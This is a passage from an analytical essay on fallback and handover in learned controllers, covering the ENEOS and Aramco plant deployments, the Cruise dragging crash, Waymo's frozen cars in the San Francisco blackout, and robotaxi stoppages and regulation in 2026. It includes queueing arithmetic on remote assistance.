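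In early 2022, the ENEOS controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS said in a talk that it has since operated for more than four years and uses about 40% less steam than manual control did, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. The plant kept its alarms, its automatic safety shutdowns and fixed limits on the controller's commands.

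Nobody took over from the controller in those 35 days, but in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators asking whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. The lack of takeovers therefore reflects the staff's willingness to wait as well as the controller's performance.

A larger deployment began in 2025 at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the removal of acidic gases. In early results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone* adds that operators intervened much less often, but gives no count.

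### The missing record of handovers

Of these cases, only the 35-day run at ENEOS has a published count of takeovers. Google, Meta and the other teams report savings, and some report on temperature limits, but none says how often a conventional controller took over, what caused each takeover, or whether one ever came too late. Without that information, outsiders cannot calculate how much of the safety came from the learned controller and how much from its fallback.

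A record with no breaches does not rule out rare failures. If hours were independent, 2,000 hours without a breach would still be consistent with a true breach rate of about 0.15%, or 13 hours a year. Real hours are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. None of the reports describes damaged equipment, but a late handover that left a room two degrees too warm for half an hour would probably never appear in a public account.

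## Robotaxis that stopped in the wrong place

A building stays cool when BCOOLER hands back control, but a driverless taxi that disengages has to stop somewhere, usually on a street with people and other cars. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car stopped after a collision and then moved again to clear the lane, with a woman trapped underneath. Waymo cars there failed in the opposite way in 2025, standing still near traffic lights that were out and blocking the streets.

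The industry calls the state a car should reach when it can't continue driving a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and doesn't guarantee that the remaining risk is small. Stopping worked as a recovery set for the taxiing aircraft because safety only meant staying on the runway.

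### A pull-over with a person underneath

On the evening of October 2, 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. It then drove another 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes on Cruise's behalf, and Cruise filed the findings with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The times below come from that report, except the time of the remote connection, which Koopman took from a law firm's investigation.

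| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts because the woman's body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Cruise's software could respond to a collision with an emergency stop or with a milder "outermost lane stop", which moved the car out of active traffic. It chose between them by estimating how severe the collision was, partly from what the car had hit and where the contact occurred. Misjudging the woman's position affected this choice, but failing to recognise her as a pedestrian did not, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person when estimating severity.

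Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of her from the laser sensors that the collision software relied on. They could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The software incorrectly placed her beside the car, recorded a side collision, and triggered the milder response.

The car was already in the outermost lane, where that response was supposed to take it. But its map had the wrong label for the lane's outer edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. With a correct label, the car might have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never tracked them.

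The software had inferred a bump on the side in a lane where other cars might hit a stationary vehicle. Pulling over would have been a reasonable default in that situation, but it caused harm because the inference was false. Zhang's fallback program could similarly raise a voltage too far after a false reading. When a default action depends on the situation, its safety depends on how accurately the system reads that situation.

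The car finally stopped because of a much cruder check, which didn't need a correct picture of the scene. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a vehicle fault. Without that check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

It is unclear how far a neural network was responsible. Exponent states that a deep-learning model predicted the movements of other road users, but Cruise removed most details of the perception system from the public version of the report. The collision response appears to have been a set of written rules, with thresholds and severity levels. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, so the system took the wrong action while working as built. The public version does not show how confident any network was. But the system's tracking of the woman had become intermittent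 before the impact, and a more cautious rule could have kept the car stopped for that reason.

### Whether to wait for a human

Koopman argues that after such a collision the car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a person is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for the minute a remote check takes. Moving at once is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. The car can't assume the chance is that low when it has just hit an unidentified object that its software treats as a person.

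Remote staff can make mistakes too. One operator saw the woman thrown onto the hood, yet the remote team's first report described a minor collision. But if the car had waited for them, it would at least not have dragged her while they worked out what had happened.

Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the lane quickly partly because it had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. After the crash, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, quotes the company's description of the defect as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary". California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that the state's reasons included its claim that the company had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting.

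### Asking before crossing

In December 2025, Waymo's cars caused trouble by waiting for a human. On December 20, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

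Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and takes its turn. In some cases, a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited in place for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

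According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It doesn't explain why the surge came so late, but the substation fire broke out only in the afternoon, and failing light may also have made the junctions harder to judge, since the sun sets at around 5 p.m. in late December.

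Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the rest, up to about 60 cases. The total of 1,593 overstates the problem with dark signals, because it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion.

Waymo does not say in its filing what triggers a request. It could be a low score from a neural network, a written rule, or both. Recognising a dark signal presumably involves learned perception, while treating it as a four-way stop sounds like a rule. The event is therefore weak evidence about whether a network's confidence was well calibrated, but it does show what can happen when very many controllers abstain as designed at the same time.

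### How the queue grows

Remote help works well when cars need it at different times. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average 10 cars need help at once, and more than 20 need it only about 0.1% of the time, so 20 helpers are nearly always enough. If instead power cuts make all 1,000 cars need help together 1% of the time, the average is still 10, but during a cut 20 helpers can help only 20 of the 1,000 cars at once. The cars run the same software, so a change that makes one hesitate is likely to affect many others.

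The backlog then builds quickly. In another invented example, 20 helpers each take one minute per request, so together they clear 20 requests a minute. If 100 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes, 800 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 40 minutes for an answer. With twice the staff, the backlog would still grow by 60 a minute.

The size of the fleet limits the queue, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose there are 800 cars and each requests help once in every eight minutes of driving. When all of them are moving, they send 100 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when only 160 cars are still moving, because they send 20 requests a minute, which the helpers can handle. The other 640 are stopped in the street, and each stop lasts about 32 minutes. If each car requested help only once an hour, the whole fleet would send about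 13 requests a minute, and the same 20 helpers could keep up.

Waymo has not published the actual rates. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened in the six hours before the suspension, and every one had needed a confirmation, the agents would have received only about 20 requests a minute. Seventy agents could have handled that if each request took one minute. So either the requests came in much sharper bursts, or each took several minutes, or far fewer agents were available for San Francisco.

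In a fleet, the score c for abstaining in Chow's rule falls as more cars abstain. The first car to ask for help loses a few seconds, while the last one in a long queue may block a junction for half an hour. A threshold for asking that suits a small fleet can therefore become harmful as the fleet grows, even if each car's judgement is unchanged. The attention budget in RTE's 2021 competition limited each agent's alarms, but a limit on each car would not prevent hundreds of cars from making their first request at the same time.

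### What the stopped cars blocked

The city's records, collected in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), show 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and a third held up a bus or tram for 41 minutes. The city says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but also that its staff recorded only some of the cases because they had more urgent work.

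Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Ending new rides did not clear the cars already in the street. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) explains that ordinary remote staff just give advice, and only a special team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle.

The hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times, spending more than two and a half hours on the line in total, and one person spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. In Schneider's terms, everyone could detect that the cars had halted, but nobody could take over their task quickly enough. There had been an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times during an emergency without getting an effective response.

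Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car as a separate case has no obvious way to find that order. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right for the individual cars, although the software that made them wait was part of the same operation.

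### Telling the cars about the blackout

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond earlier. Staff can also mark a region as having a power cut, and cars there then send fewer requests. In the queue example, this is like going from one request every eight minutes towards one an hour, which helps more than any realistic increase in staff.

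The second change makes the cars more likely to cross without a human check. Whether this is safe depends on how often the remote workers used to say no, which Waymo's filing does not report. If they almost always said yes, skipping the checks adds little risk. If they refused one request in fifty, the change could send cars into junctions where they should have waited.

The fix is also specific to power cuts. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake. An earthquake could make cars hesitate for many reasons at once and cut them off from the people who assist them remotely. The December power cut disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

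### Stoppages and rules in 2026

On March 31, 2026, between 80 and 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on ring roads and other main routes in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. The article reports that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud system, which seems to have triggered their "minimal risk" response of stopping where they were. Several cars behind them could not brake in time and hit them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

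Police reported no injuries and gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. Baidu had still not published the cause when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described a partial restart in the suburbs that August. If the reported cause is right, a written rule triggered in every car by one shared fault was enough to stop them, without any neural network being uncertain.

*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also suspended new robotaxi authorisations for several months. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires the car's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This rules out a fallback that works only if somebody answers, which was the weakness in both Wuhan and San Francisco. On an elevated road, the car must still judge what is reasonable from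 its own reading of the traffic around it, and that reading failed in the Cruise crash.

American officials have mostly asked for plans and information. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans scaled to each fleet's size, and exercises to test them. Waymo told the regulator that the December event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that both sides agreed companies relied too much on emergency workers to move disabled cars. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff and then asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

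On July 4, traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of battery power and needed towing. A car with a dead battery can't clear the road even if a remote worker responds immediately. Later that month, the mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports.

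When heavy rain flooded streets on November 18, Waymo acted earlier. It tracked the approaching storm and took some cars off the road before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. In this form of abstention, the operator withdraws cars while they can still drive to a depot, instead of leaving each car to decide when to stop. This limits how many can get stuck, but it depends on a forecast, which isn't available for a substation fire. Even with the smaller fleet, one Waymo blocked a flooded junction and another broke down on a main road.
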